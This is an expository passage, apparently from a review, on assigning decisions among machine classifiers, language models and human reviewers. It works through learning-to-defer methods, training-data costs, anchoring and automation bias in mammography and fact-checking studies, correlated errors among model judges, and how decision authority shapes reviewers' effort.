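These tests used real clinicians' decisions, which is unusual in this field, but the cases were stored ones, so the tests can't show how well radiologists would read if they saw only the scans a machine had passed on. Prospective trials in breast screening have since tested other systems. Much of the later research on deferral concerns problems that a rule for one model and one clinician leaves out, such as differences between reviewers, limits on their time and the price of training data.

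### Several reviewers with different fees and limited time

The objective extends easily to several reviewers. For each case, the system estimates each reviewer's error rates, converts them to an expected cost and adds the reviewer's fee. It then assigns the case to the reviewer or machine with the lowest total.

Suppose the agency can also use a senior caseworker who charges 60 euros and errs on 1% of valid claims and 1% of invalid ones. The expected cost of a senior review is 75 − 10p, compared with 90 − 40p for the ordinary caseworker, where p is again the probability that the claim is invalid. The senior caseworker has the lower expected cost when p is below 0.5, because most of these claims are valid and a mistake on a valid claim costs 1,500 euros. Above 0.5, the ordinary caseworker does. Adding the senior caseworker lowers the score at which review becomes worthwhile from 0.167 to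 0.147.

This rule ignores how many cases each person can take. If one reviewer were the best choice for every case, the system would send that person everything. A higher fee would reduce the load, but Alves and colleagues object that a fee fixed during training can't be adjusted for days off and changing shifts. Their method, DeCCaF, takes each reviewer's current limit as an input and assigns a whole batch of cases at once.

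Assigning cases together rather than one at a time can greatly increase the number of correct decisions. Suppose caseworkers A and B each have time for one of two claims. A is right on 95% of claims like the first and 90% of claims like the second, while B is right on 94% and 60%. If the system gives the first claim to A, who is slightly better at it, B must take the second, and on average 1.55 of the two decisions will be right. Swapping the claims raises the average to 1.84.

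DeCCaF also needs only one expert's decision per training case, whereas most earlier methods for several experts assume that every expert has judged every case. It trains a single model on the whole team's decisions, with the expert's identity as an input, so data about one expert can improve the estimates for another. It weights each training case in proportion to the cost of an error on that case.

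Alves and colleagues tested it on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts who had each judged about 2,900 past alerts. In the main setting, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting a legitimate one. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts at the lower of two alert rates, measured in units of the cost of one missed fraud.

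| Who settles the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and the bank rejects every flagged application | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by a one-vs-all method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Across six combinations of alert rate and costs, DeCCaF lowered the cost by an average of 8.4%. The drop from 4.58 to 4.0 is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers designed every analyst's decisions to cost less on average than rejecting all the alerts. The drop from 4.0 to 3.4 is better evidence, because it comes from matching alerts to analysts. In the setting with the lowest false-alarm cost and the fewest alerts, matching was no better than chance, because the system couldn't predict which analysts would be right.

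The experiment also fixed the classifier's share of the alerts at about a tenth, so it tested how to divide work among people but not how much work to give them. Unlike the queue-aware policy of Saketos and colleagues, it does not model waiting.

Alves and colleagues warn that matching cases to analysts may give the best analysts the hardest cases and so make them look worse in performance reviews. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

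Researchers are still developing better surrogate losses for deferring to several experts. Many methods extend Mozannar and Sontag's idea by adding one extra "answer" for each expert, which can leave the classifier poorly trained. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the right answer and the value of each expert separately. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses teams whose members change over time.

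### Paying for the training data

Collecting expert decisions as training data can cost more than the resulting improvement saves. If five caseworkers each judged the same 10,000 past claims at 30 euros a review, the agency would spend 1.5 million euros. Well-chosen review saved 13.91 euros per claim compared with the machine alone, or about 139,000 euros for 10,000 claims. The data would cost more than ten times that, and a learned rule would add only part of the saving.

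*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training. For each past case with a known right answer, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It then collects that expert's answer with a probability that depends on how much the deferral rules still under consideration differ on that expert. If the chance of collecting an answer was one in four, the algorithm counts that answer four times, which keeps the averages correct.

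The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert answers, and the reduction was larger with more experts. It never asks more than one expert about a case, so the agency would pay at most 300,000 euros. If the agency handles 10,000 claims a year, that is still more than two years of savings. The theoretical limit on the number of queries also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which no agency can count on.

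Another approach is to generate the missing answers. In their CIFAR-10H test, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict when people err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) takes a few past decisions from each expert and generates the rest. With ten synthetic experts, its system performed almost as well as one trained on all their real answers, even for experts who were not in the training data.

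Real caseworkers make few errors, so a small sample of their decisions gives a poor estimate of their error rate. Someone with a true error rate of 4% could easily make from one to eight mistakes in 100 claims. For a claim scored at 0.20, the agency would estimate the cost of review at 43 euros after one mistake and 134 euros after eight. Paying the claim costs 100 euros, so whether the agency defers would depend largely on chance.

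The agency's own records are the easiest data to obtain, since they already hold one decision for most claims. Alves and colleagues assumed that claims were assigned at random, but supervisors may have given the hardest ones to their best reviewers. The records may also lack the right answer for claims that nobody checked.

### Choosing what the expert sees

A person's accuracy depends on the information they have, and some of it costs money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose both the expert and any extra information to give them. Information is worth buying for an expert if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee. The best choice can therefore be an expert who would do worse than another without the extra information.

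For example, suppose an employer's payroll record costs 5 euros and halves the caseworker's error rate. On a claim scored at 0.30, the caseworker's expected errors cost 48 euros without the record and 24 with it, so the agency should buy it. If the record also halved the senior caseworker's error rate, the saving would be 6 euros, only 1 euro more than the fee.

Such a system has to learn the error rate of every combination of expert and source, and buying every source for every training case is expensive. The method uses one expert's unaided answer, which is always available, as a reference. Suppose this reference expert errs on 20% of cases. If another combination errs on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the cases the reference expert gets wrong, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 20%. Training cases without the paid information still improve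 the estimate of how often the reference expert errs.

The measured gains were small. In a fact-checking task where the system could buy relevant passages, the average loss including fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a more conventional loss function. In a fraud task where it could buy details such as payment and device data, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. All the experts were models, and people may use extra information quite differently.

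*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that corrects experts' answers before using them, whereas most deferral systems use the answers unchanged. For example, a forecaster who is consistently two degrees too high is very useful once the two degrees are subtracted. The algorithm learns such corrections while it learns which experts to consult, and it allows for the possibility that an expert looks bad early on only because the correction is unfinished. On four streams of test data, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. It needs the true outcome after every decision, which is usually available for weather forecasts but rarely for benefits claims.

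### Simulated humans

Most of these benchmarks involve no human reviewers. Alves and colleagues report that most researchers simulate experts by adding errors to standard datasets, because large public datasets with several people's decisions are scarce. Madras and colleagues used simulated experts, as did Verma and Nalisnick in their CIFAR-10 and skin-lesion tests, and Mou and colleagues for reviewers whose accuracy changes. The CIFAR-10H test used real answers, but they were picked at random from about fifty people per image, so they represent an average annotator rather than a person with particular strengths. The retinopathy study by Raghu and colleagues and the tests of CoDoC are exceptions, since both used doctors' recorded judgements.

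A typical simulated expert is perfect on some classes and guesses on the others, so a deferral rule can easily learn where the expert is reliable. Real people tend to err on hard cases, which are often hard for the machine too. The CIFAR-10H gain of 1.2 percentage points is probably closer to what an institution should expect than the 6.39 points from the simulated problems, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Before buying such a system, an institution can run it on its own past decisions and compare it with the plain rule based on calibrated scores and average reviewer error. If their expected costs are about the same, the plain rule is easier to maintain.

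### Language models as the machine

Most of the methods above assume a classifier with one score per answer. A language model that writes its answer in words has no such score, so the institution must choose a signal of confidence. One option is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, though some commercial providers don't reveal it. Another is agreement among repeated answers, which works with any model but multiplies the computing cost. Saketos and colleagues used this method with 20 answers per question. The simplest option is to ask the model for a probability. The institution needs to check any of these signals against known outcomes before comparing it with a reviewer's error rate.

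If the model also chooses the action, its choice has to follow from that probability. The October 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues measured how often it doesn't. The study used 16,000 decision prompts for each style of prompting, with action thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909. When the six small models gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Larger models did barely better. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the others.

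With direct prompting, mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would. A shift of 0.16 could lower a score from 0.30 to 0.14. The agency would then pay the claim at an expected cost of 150 euros instead of reviewing it at a cost of 78 euros.

The improvement from fine-tuning carried over well to unfamiliar subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but it depended on wording. When the costs were presented in a form absent from training, such as a bet instead of a protective measure, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. An instruction such as "refer the case if an error would be too costly" is therefore a weak basis for deferral in a small model, even after training.

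These figures don't apply to the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models were fairly but not perfectly coherent. They chose small models because many institutions must keep data on their own computers or can't afford a large model for every case. The study also measures only whether actions match beliefs, so a model that wrongly gave every claim a probability of 0.02 and paid them all would count as perfectly coherent under the agency's costs.

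The study also examined a different reason to defer, which is that the cost of an error is unknown. In half of the prompts, the researchers replaced one or both error costs with irrelevant text. When either cost is missing, no action is justified, however confident the model is about the facts. With direct prompting, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of all cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

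A single model did worse at deciding when it also had to check for missing costs. The researchers therefore used one fine-tuned model to check whether the costs were complete and another to decide the complete cases. This was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish. An institution could send the incomplete cases to a person with the authority to set the missing cost.

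## How machine advice changes the value of human review

The deferral rules so far assume that a caseworker's error rates don't depend on the machine's recommendation. That is reasonable if the caseworker never sees the recommendation, but many institutions show it, and it can change what the caseworker concludes.

If a claim has a 20% probability of being invalid, paying it without review has an expected cost of 100 euros, and an independent review has an expected cost of 82. Suppose the caseworker sees that the machine recommends payment, checks less carefully, and misses 40% of invalid claims instead of 4%. The expected cost of misses then rises from 4 to 40 euros, which raises the total expected cost of review from 82 to 118. The agency would do better to pay the claim without review. At this probability, review is worthwhile only if caseworkers miss fewer than 22% of invalid claims.

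The same recommendation may also make caseworkers less likely to stop a valid claim. If it cut their false-alarm rate from 4% to 1%, that would save 36 euros and bring the cost of review back to 82 euros. An agency that counted only the extra misses would therefore overestimate the harm.

Psychologists call this pull towards an answer already seen "anchoring", and medical researchers often call it "automation bias". Suppose it works in both directions, so that caseworkers miss 40% of the invalid claims that the machine would pay and wrongly stop 40% of the valid claims that it would stop. The review zone then shrinks from 0.167–0.966 to 0.25–0.946. In the earlier example, where caseworkers review 695 of 10,000 claims, the average cost rises from 7.84 to 14.54 euros per claim. The machine alone costs 21.75 euros per claim, so review still saves money, but only about half as much as before.

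### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

The machine misses 30% of invalid claims and an unaided caseworker misses 4%. If caseworkers checked every claim that the machine wanted to pay, it would be tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1.2% of invalid claims, or 6 in 500, would get past both. But the second rate has to be the caseworker's miss rate on the claims that the machine has already missed:

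P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(caseworker misses, given that the machine missed).

If the caseworker misses 40% of those claims, 60 in 500 get through, ten times as many.

The overlap can also be written as a correlation ρ between the two parties' errors, which is zero if they are independent. With miss rates a and b,

P(both miss) = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

In this example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1.2% to 3.0%, or 15 claims in 500. The caseworker then misses 10% of the invalid claims that the machine missed and 1.4% of the others. The caseworker's overall miss rate is still 4%, so an audit of overall accuracy would not reveal the correlation.

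Breast screening provides a real example of such overlap. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and the second reader could see the first reader's marks. Among 368 readings of a breast with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer in 52 and the second reader in 45. Both missed it in 32 readings, compared with about 6 if their errors had been independent. The second reader missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed and 4% of those the first reader had found.

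### Anchoring and correlated errors

Those 32 joint misses could have two explanations. The second readers may have relaxed when they saw no marks on the image, which would be anchoring. Or the cancers may have been hard to see, so that the second readers would have missed many of them anyway. In that case the errors are correlated because both readers relied on the same evidence. Shared training can also correlate errors. For example, a machine trained on caseworkers' past decisions may learn to accept the same forged payslips that they do.

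The distinction between anchoring and correlated errors matters because hiding the machine's advice can reduce only anchoring. Suppose that caseworkers miss 15% of the invalid claims scored at 0.2 when the advice is hidden, because these claims look convincing to everyone, and 40% when it is shown. Review costs 93 euros with the advice hidden and 118 with it shown. Hiding the advice saves 25 euros, but review still costs 11 euros more than the 82 that the agency would expect from the caseworkers' average error rate.

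To separate the two effects, researchers need to observe the same people with and without the advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme judge 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, judge them again with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 normal cases that it wrongly flagged.

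Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points per second on these images (0.44 with the AI, compared with 0.47 unaided).

The results for the wrongly flagged cases are more surprising. Readers correctly cleared only 21% of them unaided, so their errors were correlated with the AI's even though they had not seen its answer and could not have been anchored by it. When the AI's false alarms were on the screen, readers cleared 39%. They seem to have been reassured when the AI flagged nothing, but somewhat sceptical when it flagged something.

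The study was small, and because every reader did the unaided round first, practice or changed habits could explain part of the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers recommend using the results mainly to design further studies. They also found that cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, versus 25 seconds for cases with none. Lowering the AI's threshold to avoid false reassurance would therefore also raise the review cost, because it would produce more prompts.

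An agency could run the same comparison on its own claims by hiding the recommendation from caseworkers on a random sample. The effect it is looking for is large. With 50 invalid claims in each group, miss rates of 4% and 40% would mean about 2 and 20 missed claims. At a score of 0.2, getting 50 invalid claims requires about 250 claims in each group, and the agency must be able to determine which ones were invalid.

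### Does worse performance on machine errors prove over-reliance?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported even larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the best-known experiment on anchoring in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

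| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures should not go straight into a cost model. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the experiment used a simulated AI and began by establishing its credibility. The table also compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so part of each gap reflects how much correct suggestions helped.

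Experience also affected how readers of brain scans responded to wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 cases. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they read the same scans unaided. Very experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings with or without the AI. With only 30 readings per group, these results don't rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers.

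More generally, an experiment that reports only the cases the machine gets wrong can make a perfectly rational reviewer look badly biased. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of cases and a reviewer on 80%, with independent errors. If the reviewer cannot tell which disagreements are machine errors, the reviewer does best by always accepting the machine's answer. The reviewer's accuracy on the machine's errors then falls from 80% to zero, while overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

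In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a flight simulation from the 1990s in which 80 students each had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had the help of an automatic monitor, which failed to announce six of the events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But students with the monitor also responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

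The students did over-rely on the monitor when its recommendations contradicted the gauges. This happened on six other occasions, and the students followed the monitor on an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the monitor was not.

### A rule for automating, advising or leaving people alone

To find out whether advice improves decisions, one needs accuracy across all cases, including the many where the machine is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper last revised in August 2026, base a design method on this idea. They define V(x) as the probability that a person settles a case correctly after learning that the AI's calibrated probability of a positive is x. If the AI settles the case alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The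 institution should therefore automate a case when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise send it to a person.

A rational person would never be less accurate than the AI alone, because they could always copy it and would depart from it only when their own evidence was strong enough. So in this model, automation raises accuracy only where people use the AI's information badly.

The rule weights both kinds of error equally and ignores the cost of human time, but the method allows other objectives. In the benefits example, V(x) would become the expected cost of a review by a caseworker who has seen the score. The earlier review rule would then apply, with error rates that depend on the score shown.

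The method also covers partial disclosure, such as telling a person only that a case is "uncertain". It assumes that accuracy depends on the probability the message conveys, not on its wording or on which cases receive it. One set of measurements can then predict the results of untried policies. If V is convex, meaning that people do at least as well on average when they know two different probabilities as when they know only their average, the best policy is to show the exact score on every case that goes to a person.

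### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. Their database held 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. The human fact-checkers were American adults recruited online, who could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning an additional 20 dollars.

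In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability, x, on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but on different statements. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. The estimated V was approximately convex.

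The researchers used these estimates to predict the accuracy of five policies. They tested all five in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
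| People settle every case and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People settle every case and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People settle every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people decided every case, the AI's advice clearly helped, raising their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, but the AI alone would have reached 73.3%. The best policy divided the cases between people and the AI. Under that policy, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with people's own stated probabilities reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate way of pooling the two would have gained very little.

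Under the best policy, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher than with the AI alone. That comes to about 21 minutes of human work for each additional correct answer, so full automation would be cheaper for an institution whose errors cost only a few euros each.

The predictions assume that the AI's probabilities and people's are unrelated once the truth of a statement is taken into account, which is usually false when people and the AI share information. Agarwal and colleagues measured the correlation between the AI's probabilities and those of people who had not seen them, separately for true and false statements so that the truth itself would not create a correlation. It was 0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true ones. This modest correlation probably explains why people did 1.6 points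 better without the AI than the model predicted. Statements on which the AI was confident also tended to be easier for people, whereas the prediction treated the AI as moderately unsure about every statement. All five predictions were still within 1.6 points of the results.

These good predictions might not carry over to a setting where human and machine judgments are more strongly dependent. If a caseworker and a machine both rely on a single document, a score of 0.5 means that the caseworker cannot tell either, and V(0.5) will be close to one half. An agency can discover this by estimating V from its own cases, but it should not use the fact-checkers' curve.

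### Why the fact-checkers used the AI too little

These participants relied too little on the machine's advice, whereas the usual worry is that people accept whatever it recommends. When the message gave the average chance of truth as 24%, the model predicted that people would be right 73% of the time, and measured accuracy was about the same. They would have been right 76% of the time if they had always answered "false".

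This result could arise because people distrust the AI, or because they trust it about the right amount but have too much faith in their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues separated these two biases by estimating how far people's stated probabilities moved in response to each source. Removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while removing the distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. As an example of the overconfidence, 29% of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false were true.

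Professionals may underweight the AI's advice rather than overweight their own judgement. The paper contrasts its results with an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and others. In a simple model where each source should get a weight of 1 if the two are independent, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.87 and the AI 0.26. The amateur fact-checkers gave themselves 1.6 and the AI 0.8. If this difference is general, training people to recognise the limits of their own knowledge would help amateurs but do little for radiologists, who would benefit more from evidence of the AI's accuracy.

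The participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI had high confidence that it was true than when the AI's confidence was evenly split. The reduced effort made their own judgement only slightly worse. Whether reviewers have a reason to make an effort depends partly on their incentives.

The findings that mammogram readers followed the AI too much and fact-checkers followed it too little differ partly because the mammogram studies concentrated on the AI's errors, where any use of its advice looks harmful. The same person can also make both mistakes, ignoring a well-founded probability of 0.9 on one case and then stopping the search on another because the machine has marked nothing. The size and direction of the bias therefore have to be measured for each type of recommendation.

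### What happens as the machine improves

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, suggests that the fact-checking result is typical. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or machine was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the machine, but to do worse than the machine when it was better than people. Decision tasks showed losses, while results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something.

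These averages undermine the assumption that giving a human the final say over a good machine makes it safer. They concern advice, not deferral, so they don't count against dividing cases between people and machines.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the balance shifts with a newer model by keeping the human curve V and replacing GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On most of these statements, people would barely do better than the model. If people saw Sol's probability and classified every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

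No one has tested this estimate with new participants. It assumes that people respond to a stated probability the same way whichever model it comes from, but they might well learn to trust a better model more. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so its real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, which would leave people even less to correct.

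The effect of anchoring also depends on where in the process it occurs. In simulations based on about 149,000 past screening episodes in Victoria, Australia, an AI replaced one of the first two mammogram readers, and a third reader settled disagreements. The share of cancers found rose from 79.8% to 82.3%, provided that the AI's answer did not influence the third reader. The gain would disappear if the third reader changed their answer to match the AI's in about 30% of the cases where they disagreed with it. In a programme with only one radiologist per mammogram, the same tendency would improve results, because this AI was more accurate than the average radiologist.

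### Reading the case before seeing the advice

Having reviewers judge the case first is meant to keep them from anchoring on the machine's advice. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends this to trainees as the easiest protection available, but a study he led suggests that it does little good if reviewers can change their minds afterwards.

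AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. When the AI's answer came first, readers followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they wrongly revised their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%), so the order made no clear difference.

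A blind first reading protects against anchoring only if the caseworker's first answer still affects the decision. The agency could make the blind finding final, or record it and send disagreements with the machine to a second caseworker who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. The second option costs another 30 euros per disagreement.

An agency can hide the score from caseworkers and still benefit from it, because it has already used the score to choose which claims to review. With an independent caseworker whose error rate is 4%, the agency should stop a claim found invalid if its score is above 0.111 and pay a claim found valid if its score is below 0.986. All reviewed claims score between those two values, so the caseworker's finding should decide each one regardless of its exact score. The machine's advice becomes more useful when caseworkers are less accurate or can report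 how sure they are.

Blind reviewers can still learn something from being sent a case. In the benefits example, 56% of the 695 claims worth reviewing are invalid, compared with 5% of all claims, and caseworkers will soon notice. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe on the same issue in mammography. If software removed half of the examinations, the share with cancer among the rest could double from 0.4% to 0.8%, and people miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rarer. A higher share of invalid claims might therefore lead reviewers to miss fewer of them, though it could also make reviewers quicker to suspect valid claims. An agency should measure reviewers' error rates on the mix of claims they will review.

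### Showing only some of the advice

Under selective disclosure, the software shows its answer where it is reliable and otherwise tells the reviewer to rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of such a system, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. The system sorts mammograms into those with a reliable positive prediction, those with a reliable negative prediction, and those that are uncertain. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this system, 73.3% with a standard AI display and 61.7% unaided, with no significant difference in specificity.

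This is promising, but the test set was very different from ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of the women whom the unaided radiologists cleared had no cancer, whereas in a screening population the figure would be above 99%. The overall measure of how well readers separated cancers from normal cases did not differ significantly, so some of the gain may come from readers becoming more willing to recall women. Because cancer is rare in real screening, even a small increase in false alarms could outweigh the benefit.

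The fact-checking experiment also raises the question of whether such displays are needed. When the AI's answer is reliable enough to recommend, people may reduce accuracy by overruling it, and when the answer is uncertain, showing it adds almost nothing. An institution that can legally automate the cases where the AI is reliable may therefore not need a display. If a person must decide every case, showing three levels of confidence works about as well as showing an exact probability.

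Explanations are another way to help reviewers decide when to believe the machine. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps showing which parts of the image influenced the AI roughly halved both kinds of anchoring, to 17.8% and 17.2%. However, each radiologist saw the heatmaps only in the third and last round of reading the same mammograms, so familiarity with the images may have contributed to the drop. Pesapane also warns trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

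Labelling the source of the first opinion seems to help a little. In half the cases in the double-reading study, Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether the first opinion came from the AI or a radiologist. This raised the share of the first reader's errors that they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague, mainly by dismissing the AI's false alarms. Institutions worried about deference to machines should therefore also check for deference to colleagues.

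In a second experiment using the flight simulation, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither an instruction to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about the bias lowered the average number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the monitor had missed. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

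### Choosing reviewers who make different mistakes

Both crew members had the same monitor and screen, which may be why the second added so little. To reduce correlated errors, an institution needs reviewers who make mistakes on different cases. This is especially important when the reviewers are language models, because they are cheap to add and their agreement is easy to mistake for strong evidence.

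Several studies measure this with an effective number of votes. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined vote carries about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. Some of these items may have had wrong labels, as many of Sol's apparent errors did, so the true correlation could be lower.

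The effective number of reviewers cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more combinations with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.8. The panel still outperformed every individual model in it.

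Using models from different developers reduces shared errors, but only modestly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of claims would both be wrong on 1% of claims if their errors were independent, 5.8% with a correlation of 0.53, and 4.1% with a correlation of 0.34. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

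A person may be a more independent check on a model than another model is. The correlations of 0.133 and 0.200 between fact-checkers and GPT-4o are lower than most of these, but they are not strictly comparable because they measure agreement in stated probabilities, not in errors. The fact-checkers could also search the web, which GPT-4o could not.

New evidence may therefore be more valuable than another reviewer. If the machine fails to detect a forged payslip, a second caseworker who reads it will often miss the forgery too, but a phone call to the employer could expose it. If caseworkers miss 15% of the invalid claims scored at 0.2, a second caseworker would cost 30 euros and save at most 15, while a call that cut the miss rate to 4% would cost 5 euros and save 11.

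## Authority, effort and private information

A phone call to the employer can expose a forged payslip, but only if the caseworker makes the effort to call. In the models so far, the caseworker's error rates depend on the claim, the workload and the advice on the screen. They also depend on what the caseworker gains from checking, which can change with who has the final say, how good the machine is and who takes the blame for a mistake.

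### Authority as a reason to make an effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that must give the final say to either an employee or a machine. For example, a company is filling a job, and most candidates are so unsuitable that leaving the job vacant is better than choosing at random. One candidate is best for the company, and another is the hiring manager's favourite. The manager can work harder to raise the chance of finding out which candidates are good, but the extra effort is a burden. The machine finds the company's best candidate with a fixed probability. Whichever of them doesn't have the final say can still suggest a candidate, and the company hires that person if the other's search fails.

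Let e be the chance that the manager's search succeeds and E the chance that the machine's does. The best candidate is worth 1 to the company and the manager's favourite is worth α, which is at most 1. The company's expected payoff is

- if the manager has authority: eα + (1 − e)E
- if the machine has authority: E + (1 − E)eα.

If e were fixed, the machine should always have authority, because the second payoff is larger by eE(1 − α). But the manager chooses e. When the machine has authority, the manager's work affects the outcome only if the machine finds nobody, so the manager has less reason to do it.

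To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose the manager's favourite is worth 0.9 to the company and the machine succeeds 60% of the time. The manager gains 0.8 if the company hires the favourite and 0.16 if it hires its own best candidate, and effort e reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2.

| Arrangement | Chance that the manager's search succeeds | Company's payoff | Payoff if that chance stayed at 80% |
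|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 80% | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Manager has authority | 70% | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Machine has authority | 32% | 0.715 | 0.888 |

A company using a fixed-effort model would choose machine authority and end up slightly worse off than with no machine. Machine authority is best only when the machine succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

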